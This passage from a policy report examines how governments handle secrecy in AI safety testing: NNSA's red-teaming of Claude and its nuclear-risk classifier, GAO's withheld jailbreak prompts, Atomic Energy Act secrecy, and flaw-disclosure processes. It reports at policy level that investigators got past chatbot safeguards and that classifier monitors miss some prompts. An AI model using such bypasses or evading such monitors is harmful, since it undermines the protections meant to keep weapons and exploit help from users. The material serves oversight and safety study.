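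The annex could contain details from the classified briefings, but the contents list does not connect it to any of the report's five findings. The fifth finding is that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that the models' behaviour and security may differ from those of other models in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, called this part of the argument "a bit handwavy" and pointed out that any AI system could have hidden security problems, wherever it was made.

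The annex may or may not contain stronger evidence for this finding. Uren could not tell from the public text, and the existence of an annex should not make a weak public argument more convincing.

### How Congress clears intelligence material

House members may see classified information only after swearing not to disclose it except as the House or its rules authorise. Printing an intelligence agency's information does not declassify it, so committees usually ask the agency to review a draft, then move whatever the agency refuses to clear into an annex.

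House rules let the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence vote to publish classified information it received from the executive branch, even if the executive branch wants it kept secret. The President then has five days to object in writing, on the ground that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If he objects, the committee can refer the question to the full House. The two committees behind the AI report did not have this power, because the procedure applies only to the Intelligence Committee.

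No public account explains which agencies reviewed the committees' report, what changes they requested or who approved the division between the main text and the annex. The agencies that briefed the committees probably had a say over their own information.

Committees can avoid much of this work by using information that agencies have already published. The foreword cites an advisory that the FBI, the NSA and CISA issued on 8 September. In it, the agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through "distillation", which means training a model on another model's outputs. They named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and described the activity as "likely with Chinese government awareness", the Associated Press (2026) reported. China rejected the accusations. The committees could repeat the advisory's claims without new clearance,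 but doing so does not reveal the intelligence behind them.

Other alarming claims in the foreword also come from sources outside the annex. The chairmen cite an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, and NIST's finding that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. They rely on public reports for their claims about attacks on South Korean banks.

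### Removing details and dividing a report

| | GAO report | House report |
|---|---|---|
| How the authors withheld information | They removed details from one text | They put secret material in a separate annex |
| What readers can examine | The test design, errors in the plans, the companies' letters and GAO's replies | The company case studies, published advisories, and figures on prices and usage |
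| What readers cannot check | The exact prompts, and how much of each plan came from the platform | What the annex contains and whether it supports the public findings |

GAO's approach lets readers see roughly where information is missing. GAO disclosed that its investigators used prompts to get past four companies' safeguards, and that it withheld those prompts. It also printed the companies' letters, so readers can judge their objections. But readers cannot repeat the original tests, and testing a current model would not show whether GAO described the older model correctly.

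A classified annex can let members of Congress and staff with the right clearance read the evidence in full, while GAO's public text gives senators no more detail than anyone else gets. GAO could brief senators separately on the prompts, but no such briefing is publicly known. The disadvantage of an annex is that other readers may not know which public claims depend on it.

Critics can still dispute the cost comparison in the public part of the House report without access to the annex. Uren noted that American models could cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones when companies paid by the amount of text processed, and that the committees had not evaluated the cost of running an open-weight model on a company's own computers.

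The committees could have made the division clearer by marking each finding that relied on classified evidence, if the agencies agreed that this was safe. GAO could have roughly described what the platforms and the investigators each contributed to the plans, without printing usable instructions. Hassan, who is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January, has promised an early hearing on AI risks. Senators could use a closed session to ask GAO for the prompts and examine OpenAI's objection themselves.

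## Nuclear secrets in AI safety testing

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapons can be secret even if no official has decided to classify it, unlike the information in the cases so far. This makes AI testing difficult, because a general-purpose model might explain part of a weapon's design to a user, and the people best able to tell whether the explanation is correct are generally not allowed to discuss it. In 2024, Anthropic began working on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile.

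### What the Atomic Energy Act makes secret

The Act defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or moved out of the category. All Restricted Data is secret until an official releases it.

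Lawyers call such information "born secret". According to Zhang and Henderson in *AI “Born Secret”?*, the rule applies whether the information comes from a government laboratory, a private company, or a student working alone. A person who communicates Restricted Data can go to prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that somebody will use the data to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

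The definition covers much more than what is still secret. The government long ago declassified most of the science behind civilian power reactors, so universities can teach it and a chatbot can help students with it. The remaining secrets mostly concern weapons and some ways of producing the material for them.

In practice, somebody still has to recognise Restricted Data before anyone can protect it. In 2001, the Energy Department classified information about SILEX, a private Australian company's method of enriching uranium with lasers. On the born-secret theory, the information had been Restricted Data all along, but the company needed the department to identify which parts were secret.

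### Who can release nuclear information

The Energy Department may declassify Restricted Data if publishing it would not cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". It needs the Defense Department's agreement to declassify some military information.

| Type of information | Who decides on release |
|---|---|
| Restricted Data in general | The Energy Department |
| Restricted Data that mainly concerns the military use of atomic weapons | The Energy and Defense Departments jointly, or the President if they disagree |
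| Formerly Restricted Data | The Energy and Defense Departments jointly |

Despite its name, Formerly Restricted Data is still classified. The Departments of Energy and Defense move information into this category when it mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons and the armed forces can protect it much like other defence secrets. The size of the US nuclear stockpile has been in this category. In July 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration announced a newly declassified figure of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023.

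Only the Energy Department can declassify Restricted Data, even when the material appears in another agency's own report. If CAISI found Restricted Data in a document that a journalist had requested, it would have to refer the document to the Energy Department. The rule exists partly because a reviewer without weapons training might not realise that a harmless-looking number reveals something about a warhead.

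The time limits in Executive Order 13526 do not apply to Restricted Data, so it is not automatically declassified after 25 years. In 1998, Congress required agencies to check old records page by page for nuclear information before releasing them, unless the records were very unlikely to contain any. A requester who sues under FOIA has few grounds to challenge the withholding of Restricted Data, because courts accept the Atomic Energy Act as a basis for withholding under Exemption 3. The agency does not have to show that an official properly classified the information under the executive order.

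### The tests of Claude and the list of warning signs

Anthropic dated its partnership with NNSA to April 2024 in an August 2025 post, but to February 2024 in later reports. The public learned of the tests in November 2024 from Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). A month earlier, President Biden had called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings.

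NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, trying to get them to give dangerous answers. They could not give Anthropic the marked answers. If Claude had described two possible designs for a component and NNSA had marked one correct, Anthropic's staff would have learned which design works. Anthropic also could not give the weapons agency its users' conversations as test material, because it had promised to protect them.

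NNSA avoided the first problem by writing a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't name the level, but it used the list to build part of a commercial product, which suggests the list was unclassified.

Anthropic's staff turned the indicators into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. To test it without real conversations, they used example prompts from NNSA to generate similar synthetic ones, more than 300 in all, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic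 then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

| Information | What NNSA had | What Anthropic had | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the red-teaming | Full results | Overall measures and guidance | Nothing |
| Warning signs | The list and the secret knowledge behind it | The list | A general description |
| Synthetic prompts | Its own examples and the test results | All the prompts | Their approximate number |
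| Classifier's performance | The test results | The test results and its record on real traffic | Three percentages and a few anecdotes |
| Users' conversations | None, by Anthropic's account | The conversations | One type of false alarm |

The arrangement avoided the usual dispute over who clears a joint document. NNSA made one decision about the list before handing it over, so Anthropic could use it without asking about every prompt. A declassified copy of the red-teaming report would have taken much longer to prepare and might have been less useful to the engineers.

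### How well the classifier worked

In the synthetic test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic did not state what share of the prompts were harmful, but it was about 73%. The classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, and these made up 3.8% of all prompts (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73).

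Nearly three quarters of the prompts were therefore harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. That is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance (0.99⁸⁰) of flagging none of the 80, but it would flag about 10,000 in a million.

Anthropic wrote that its results suggested the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions, but in the same post it reported false positives from a trial on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

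To show that the classifier caught real problems, Anthropic reported that it had flagged prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is a better test than synthetic prompts, although the red-teamers were still employees trying to sound dangerous. Anthropic published no detection rate or false-alarm rate for real traffic, and the nuclear sections of its later reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 do not update the August 2025 figures.

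### The government's break with Anthropic

The cooperation came into doubt in early 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He allowed a six-month phase-out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026).

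The order to stop using Claude did not necessarily end NNSA's tests of it, since checking a product for danger is different from relying on it. The government also kept some ties with Anthropic, and later briefed the company on the government's framework for reviewing models. But neither fact shows whether the nuclear tests continued. Anthropic's description of the partnership dates from 2025, before the dispute, and may be out of date by late 2026.

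### Other developers

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, so that others could build similar safeguards with NNSA. It is unclear whether any did. The forum's January 2026 research update, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard but names no company that uses NNSA's indicators.

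The Forum largely avoided the question of weapon design because experts at its 2025 workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation warned that progress would be hard without highly classified information. It concentrated instead on whether AI could help somebody steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility. Secrecy was a problem there too, because developers who do not know a facility's weaknesses can struggle to design a realistic test or decide what result should worry them. The Forum wants to develop tests that need no sensitive or classified information, and it promises on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page to publish material only after careful expert review.

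OpenAI had already tested its o1 model on nuclear questions written from unclassified information. It reported the results in December 2024 in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not fully assess some steps in developing a weapon without classified information or Restricted Data, and that a thorough evaluation would require the Energy Department. Because OpenAI had no access to the secrets, it could publish its scores, but they did not cover the most sensitive questions.

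### What system cards report

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) have the same short paragraph on nuclear risks. In it, Anthropic states that it does not run its own tests for these risks, that NNSA evaluates the models, and that it does "not publish the results of these evaluations". NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance".

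The sections on biology run to many pages. In one test, experts used Opus 4.5 to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, would be an important warning sign. The experts averaged 5.8, down from 8.36 with an earlier model, so a reader can see that the models were improving and Opus 4.5 was fairly close to the threshold. On another virology test, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, just below the 0.80 at which Anthropic would count the ability as present.

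Anthropic published these scores without revealing how to make a virus. CAISI also took part in the biology tests, so a government contribution does not in itself prevent publication. The difference from nuclear testing is probably who controls the information. Companies and nonprofits wrote many of the biology tests, and US law has no born-secret category for biology. NNSA's tests depend on information that only the Energy Department, sometimes jointly with the Defense Department, can release.

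By the summer of 2026, Anthropic may have dropped even the short paragraph on nuclear risks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, lists sections on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and cyber abilities, but none on nuclear risks. The cyber section covers five capability tests and an evaluation by UK AISI. The change followed a revision of the company's safety policy. Anthropic's weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 2025, but its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview listed only chemical and biological ones.

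The change does not prove that nuclear testing stopped. In its record of revisions to the policy, Anthropic gives no reason for leaving nuclear weapons out. It may have judged the risk to be lower, a view with some support among the experts the Forum consulted. They thought the main obstacle for an attacker was getting high-quality nuclear material, not learning how to use it. Getting materials is less of an obstacle for a biological attacker.

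Publishing a total nuclear score would reveal little about how to build a weapon. But it could help someone who wants to build one choose a model, and a very high score would confirm that a chatbot can piece together nuclear secrets from its training data. NNSA could reduce both risks by announcing only the model's name, the test date and whether the result exceeded a limit. Readers would then have a statement from the agency that ran the test, which Anthropic's system cards do not provide.

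### Can outsiders trust the results?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute, she called Anthropic's promise a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

If she is right, a reassuring result from NNSA might show only that Claude had not learned any secrets, not that its safeguards could stop it from revealing them. An outsider cannot tell which, because nobody has published the prompts, the answers or the scores. The classifier's 94.8% figure is no easier to check, since it depends on which conversations NNSA and Anthropic labelled as harmful.

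One reply to Khlaaf is that a model may be able to reveal a secret that wasn't in its training data. Zhang and Henderson recall John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used public information to design a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976. A model trained on far more physics than Phillips had read might combine public facts in a similar way. This answers her claim that the classifier is moot, although it doesn't show that Claude can combine facts this way.

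Anthropic responds to concerns about verification by saying that it did not assess its own work. NNSA red-teamed the models, supplied the indicators and checked the classifier's labels, and it probably knows more about the subject than any independent reviewer could. NNSA's role is a good reason to trust the labels, but a weaker reason to trust the classifier on real traffic, because only Anthropic sees those conversations and decides which alarms were false.

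GAO, which has already tested chatbots for Congress, could check these claims without full publication by sending auditors with nuclear clearances to read NNSA's results. The auditors could then publish an opinion on whether the tests were thorough, once the Energy Department had confirmed that the text contained no Restricted Data. The public would still be relying on the auditors' judgment, but the auditors would have no stake in Claude's reputation.

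### The Progressive case

The law is least settled on whether a model's answer can be Restricted Data even if nobody gave the model a secret, a question that arises in testing. The closest precedent is *United States v. The Progressive*, a 1979 case about a magazine.

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and studied published sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions. *The Progressive*, a political monthly, planned to print his article, and the government went to court under the Atomic Energy Act to block publication. The government accepted that much of the information was public, but argued that the article presented "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". This argument resembles the compilation rule in Executive Order 13526, but the government applied it to a journalist who had never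 held a clearance.

Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide to the bomb. He also recognised that American courts rarely impose a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance. He nevertheless issued a preliminary injunction in March 1979, because he thought it worse to risk contributing to nuclear war by wrongly allowing publication than to restrict press freedom by wrongly blocking it.

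The injunction lasted about six months. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. No higher court decided whether the injunction was constitutional, so Warren's reasoning does not bind other judges.

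### Can a model's answer be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would apply the Act to a model. If a chatbot combined public sources into instructions for a bomb, its answer would resemble Morland's article. Under the born-secret rule, that answer could be Restricted Data even though the sources were public.

It is harder to say who would have broken the law. The criminal provisions require intent or a reason to expect harm, and a developer does not write its model's individual answers and usually does not read them. Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren took a narrow view of this requirement. Once the government had shown that the article could cause harm, he seemed to assume that the magazine had reason to believe it would. A developer that had publicly warned about nuclear risks from its models would find it especially hard to plead ignorance.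 This reading could discourage companies from looking for such risks and reporting them.

The answer may also depend on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter its outputs, so Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the outputs would be secret. If the developer lets people download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, filters are much harder to enforce. The weights might then be Restricted Data if users could extract nuclear secrets from them. Nobody has a reliable way to find which of the billions of weights hold such a secret, so the government might have to treat the whole model as classified.

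The First Amendment could limit the government's power to control the publication of information about AI. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) regard the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but argue that doing so would be a classic prior restraint. They think the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms and, at least in some respects, the text it generates, but probably not its weights. If they are right, the government would find it easier to restrict the release of a model than to stop someone from publishing the text it generates.

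Similar uncertainty exists outside nuclear law. According to an article in Just Security, frontier models can probably already generate technical information that falls under US export controls, such as details of military equipment. A foreign user could obtain it through an ordinary chatbot without having the model's weights.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish guidance on when a model raises nuclear-secrecy questions and how developers should test for them. They note that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for the smaller ones that will build equally capable models later. A small developer without cleared staff cannot judge whether a suspicious answer is correct, and it may not know whom to ask. If it plans to release the model's weights, it needs to find out whether the answer is correct before doing so, because neither the developer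 nor the Energy Department can recall the model once people have downloaded it.

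## How US agencies decide whether to disclose software flaws

Developers lack clear guidance on nuclear secrets, but for newly found software flaws, the US government has published which agencies help decide whether to disclose them and how long each has to respond. This procedure, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, covers flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, often called zero-days. An agency that finds one can tell the maker, who can then fix the product for everyone. Or it can keep the flaw secret so that spies, soldiers or police can use it to break into a target's computer, at the risk that someone else will find it too.

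Flaws that agencies keep secret can also leak. In 2017, hackers used EternalBlue, a stolen NSA tool, to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organizations had not installed it.

### The 2017 charter

The White House published the current charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, on 15 November 2017. Agencies had followed an earlier version since 2010, but the public saw it only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for it under FOIA. The 2017 charter applies to government agencies and their contractors. It favours disclosure unless an agency can show "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

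The Equities Review Board makes the decisions. Its ten members are the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the Departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. Other agencies may join a discussion if they have a stake in the flaw. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, serves as the secretariat, circulating submissions and keeping records.

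| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The agency that found the flaw describes it to the secretariat, names the affected products and recommends disclosure or secrecy | As soon as practicable |
| The secretariat notifies the other agencies and asks whether they have an equity | One business day |
| Agencies with an equity accept the recommendation or object | Five business days |
| Agencies that disagree discuss the flaw with the secretariat and the agency that found it | Seven business days |
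| The board decides | None, but it meets monthly, or sooner if necessary |
| An agency with an equity contests the decision | None |
| After a decision to disclose, the agency that found the flaw tells the maker | Seven business days, when possible |
| After a decision to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders | Every year |

The fixed time limits add up to 20 business days, plus the wait for a board meeting. The board tries to reach consensus and takes a majority vote if it can't. Its decision is preliminary, because an agency with a stake in it can dispute it before the National Security Council's committees. No agency has the kind of formal veto that the originator of classified information has.

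The board also has options between full disclosure and silence. It can limit how the government uses the flaw, warn allied governments in secret, or tell some organizations how to protect themselves without explaining why.

### What the agencies weigh

An annex to the charter lists the questions board members should consider. Most concern defence: how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely an attacker is to find the flaw, and whether the maker would repair it. Members must also ask whether enough users would install the repair, since attackers can study it to find the flaw. This danger is growing. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that an AI research agent found one flaw that attackers exploited within four days of its public disclosure.

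On the other side, members consider how useful the flaw would be for intelligence, military operations or criminal investigations, whether other means would do the same job, and whether disclosure would expose a secret source or method. The last two groups of questions concern how much relations with industry and with other countries would suffer if it came out that the government knew about the flaw.

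The charter recommends objective methods but doesn't assign weights to the questions. Two agencies could therefore agree on all the facts and still vote differently if one cares more about hospitals and the other about a foreign military network.

### Exceptions and published figures

The charter exempts flaws from a vote if they are covered by agreements with foreign or private partners or connected with sensitive operations. The annex that defines these categories is classified. Agencies report these flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many there are. The charter also exempts flaws found through security research or incident response if somebody intends to disclose them quickly. It does not cover badly configured devices or the misuse of a product's ordinary features.

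Congress requires the Director of National Intelligence to report on the process every year. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the full report is classified and gives the numbers of flaws submitted, excluded and disclosed. An unclassified appendix must give the number disclosed and how many of those are known to have been repaired.

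The latest known appendix, ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were reconsidered from earlier years, which suggests that the board sometimes changes its mind. Without the number of flaws kept secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government disclosed most of them or very few. The intelligence agencies also could not say how many of the 39 had been repaired because they did not collect that information, although the charter expects the disclosing agency to follow up with the maker.

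The charter puts the White House Cybersecurity Coordinator, or an equivalent successor, in charge of the process. The first Trump administration abolished that post in 2018, according to *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. No published amendment to the charter is known, and the public charter does not name the present successor.

*To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) found that the disclosure process lacked accountability, transparency and public trust. Other critics have called for private-sector members, agreed standards of assessment and shorter periods of secrecy, according to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, who was White House Cybersecurity Coordinator under President Obama, wrote that the process must change to handle the coming flood of AI-discovered flaws.

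The increase is already visible in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Help Net Security reports that monthly entries rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, or about 350 a day. That daily figure is nine times the number of flaws the government disclosed through its process in all of 2023. Most of the flaws in CVE never pass through the government, so the board reviews far fewer. But if agencies start using the same AI tools to search for flaws, a board of ten departments that meets once a month could quickly fall behind.

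### A flaw found during a model test

Suppose a CAISI tester gives an unreleased frontier model a copy of a program that employees use to reach their office network from home. The model finds a way to log in without a password, and the tester confirms that it works. The program's maker does not know about the flaw, and nobody has published it.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has a seat on the board. On Monday, Commerce sends the NSA secretariat a description of the flaw and recommends disclosure. The other agencies hear about it by Tuesday and have until the following Tuesday to respond. Homeland Security agrees with Commerce because federal offices and hospitals use the affected program. The NSA's intelligence staff object because a foreign ministry also uses it. The agencies then have until Thursday of the third week to reach agreement. If they don't, the board considers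 the flaw at its next meeting.

The vote should take into account that an AI model found the flaw. One of the charter's questions is how likely an attacker is to find it, and one model's success is evidence that other models could find it too. The NSA might point to the commercial version's safeguards against requests to find flaws, but these would not stop somebody using an open-weight model of similar ability. CAISI estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was only about eight months behind the frontier. That estimate was of general ability, so it only roughly indicates when an open model could find a particular flaw, but a yearly review still looks slow. If the board decided in January to keep the flaw secret, an open model might be able to find it in September, four months before the board had to review the decision.

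If the board votes for disclosure and the NSA does not contest the result, Commerce tells the software's maker, within seven business days if possible. The maker writes a fix, and the public normally learns of the flaw when the fix is released. If the NSA wins the vote instead, CAISI must keep the flaw out of any report on the model. CAISI might still be able to publish the model's overall score, but that would require a separate clearance decision because the board decides only what happens to the flaw and has no procedure for the report.

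The charter also has no rule about the AI developer. If the test ran on the developer's computers, its staff could read the test record and learn about the flaw at the same time as CAISI. The charter would still count the flaw as unknown to the public, because that depends on what the maker of the remote-access program knows, and the maker is a different company. Unless the developer has promised confidentiality, it could tell the maker while the board is still deciding. If it has, the agreement might bring the flaw under the exception for private partners, but the details of that exception are classified.

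A weakness in the model's own safeguards would be harder to classify. The charter predates today's chatbots and does not mention AI models. A jailbreak resembles a software flaw, since an attacker uses it to get past a protection. But the attacker does so by typing text into the normal input box, which might count as misuse of an ordinary feature.

### When a company's model finds the flaw

Much of the work of finding software flaws now happens outside government. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to its Mythos model so they could check their own and other important software. They reportedly found 10,000 significant flaws in a month, according to TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*. The charter imposes no duty on a private developer in Anthropic's position, so the developer may tell the software's maker, tell the government,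 or say nothing.

The government's handling of a flaw may depend on which office a developer tells and why. A report to CISA so that the software's maker can fix the flaw should fall under the exception for security research, so the NSA would get no vote. If a developer showed the flaw to the NSA during a pre-release review, the government would have learned of an unknown flaw, and the charter would seem to apply unless the company has an agreement with the NSA that moves the flaw into one of the classified exceptions. The charter was not written with such reviews in mind, and the review framework that might settle the question is secret.

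These large totals also call for caution. By mid-2026, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Glasswing, but only 126 had led to published CVE entries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Some of the rest may be duplicates, false alarms or flaws still awaiting repair. Others may never get a CVE entry because companies that run software on their own servers often fix it without requesting one. The Trump administration created GOLD EAGLE partly to sort through such findings.

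### GOLD EAGLE

The White House announced GOLD EAGLE on 14 July 2026 as a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. It carries out a section of Executive Order 14409 that directed the Treasury to form such a body with the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators. Under the order, its four main jobs are to keep different organizations' searches from interfering with each other, find and confirm flaws, decide which to fix first, and get the repairs to users.

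The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that the clearinghouse was housed in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and Homeland Security, including CISA. At first, the administration did not specify who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). By early September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, by the law firm Wiley on Mondaq, described the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as joint managers.

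Companies take part in GOLD EAGLE voluntarily and mainly contribute reports of flaws. GOLD EAGLE cannot order anyone to fix them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic said it would participate, but that the government did not name the companies involved.

CISA gave the clearest account of how the clearinghouse works on 14 August, when it launched the software behind it. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, the software takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's requirements become cases in VINCE, an existing platform run by Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers and software makers work out a repair and decide when to publish. An earlier article by lawyers at Steptoe, Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, described the opposite order,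 in which anyone could report a flaw through VINCE, even anonymously, and VINCE would pass it to GOLD EAGLE. Both routes may exist, since CISA called GOLD EAGLE an additional channel.

CISA also said its disclosure programme would continue under established standards. CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre, has long had a policy of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not they have been fixed, except in special circumstances. Flaws reported to VINCE through GOLD EAGLE would presumably be about as likely to be published.

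The Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, helps run the clearinghouse, which receives unrepaired flaws. No known public document bars the department from using those flaws before the makers fix them, which matters to a company deciding whether to join. The exception for security research keeps a flaw meant for quick disclosure out of the board's vote, but it does not clearly forbid an agency that has seen the flaw from exploiting it in the meantime. The clearinghouse may have private terms that forbid this, though the government listed none in its October reply to Protect Democracy.

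Little is publicly known about GOLD EAGLE's work after early September, including how many flaws it has handled, but it is still needed. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reported in November that an NSA communications system had failed while the agency was repairing a flaw discovered with heavy AI assistance. By then, security workers were calling the previous month "Black October" because of the number of urgent repairs.

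### Doubts about the clearinghouse

Some specialists questioned whether the government needed to build anything. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Corridor, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that private companies were already doing a great job, and that Congress had given the government's part of the work to CISA. He wanted the administration to restaff that agency, which has lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump returned to office. CISA says GOLD EAGLE supplements private efforts and does not replace them, which partly answers the complaint about duplication but does not address the staffing problem.

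Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, was more hopeful. She thought a clearinghouse that confirmed reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would have real value, but said CERT/CC did not have the money for enough analysts. Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait for weeks or months. Paul Ruggiero of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute said VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and prioritise reports. That should shorten the queue for the first check, but CERT/CC staff would still have to persuade software makers to act, which people do much better than software.

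Moussouris also objected to the Treasury's leading role, because researchers had spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and CISA. The administration had a reason to choose the Treasury, since large banks were among the first users of Mythos. But the Treasury's relationships with banks are of limited help in working with the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software.

Her most serious warning was that a thief who broke into a central store of unrepaired flaws would not need to attack a thousand software projects separately. Attackers already have this incentive to steal any large company's list of flaws, but GOLD EAGLE would combine many such lists. Officials have not publicly explained how they protect it.

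Companies may also hesitate to contribute. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, raised this problem in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, saying there was little detail about protections for those who share. The main legal protections come from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was then close to expiring. In the same article, Costello, who defended the clearinghouse, said it would "level the playing field" by passing what AI discovers to the wider security community.

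Moussouris suggested that the Treasury measure the situation at the start, or else "nobody will ever know if this helped". The useful figures would be how many flaws users had repaired and how long the repairs took, both of which are missing from the intelligence director's appendix. A count of reports received would not be enough.

### Could the same rules work for reports on AI?

The charter's deadlines would be the easiest feature to borrow, since reviews of CAISI's drafts have no known time limit. Five business days is probably too short for a long technical report, but GAO manages with 7 to 30 days for comments on its drafts. The hard part is deciding what happens when a reviewer misses the deadline. The authors could publish unclassified material anyway, but they could not publish another agency's classified paragraph without its approval, however late the reply.

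A public list of members would show which agencies could have objected to a report, but not which ones did. The review board does not publish its votes, and ONCD's joint reply to Protect Democracy similarly hid any disagreement among the four agencies. The NSA also manages the paperwork for disputes in which it often has the most to lose from disclosure. A similar arrangement for AI reports would do little for public confidence.

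The presumption in favour of disclosure could help with the large amount of sensitive but unclassified material. An agency that wanted to remove a score would have to show an overriding interest in keeping it secret, whereas officials can now simply decline to publish. Majority voting would not work as well, because a board could not outvote the originator of classified information, or the Energy Department on nuclear secrets, unless the rules on declassification changed.

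Hickok complained that Executive Order 14409 does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress, and De Mooy proposed annual statistics on the pre-release reviews. Such statistics would fill a gap, but they can be uninformative, as the count of 39 disclosures in 2023 shows. If CAISI said it had published four reports, readers would also need to know how many it had finished and how many another agency had blocked.

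The comparison with AI systems is limited because the maker of flawed software can usually repair it. The government tells the maker first, and once people have installed the repair, the flaw is of little use to attackers. A jailbreak can sometimes be handled the same way, with a private warning to the developer and publication later. This approach doesn't work for a finding that a model is good at breaking into networks, because the developer may be unable to remove that ability without weakening the programming skill that customers pay for. Officials would have to decide whether to publish the finding while the danger remained.

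## UK evaluation reports and publications issued jointly by several governments

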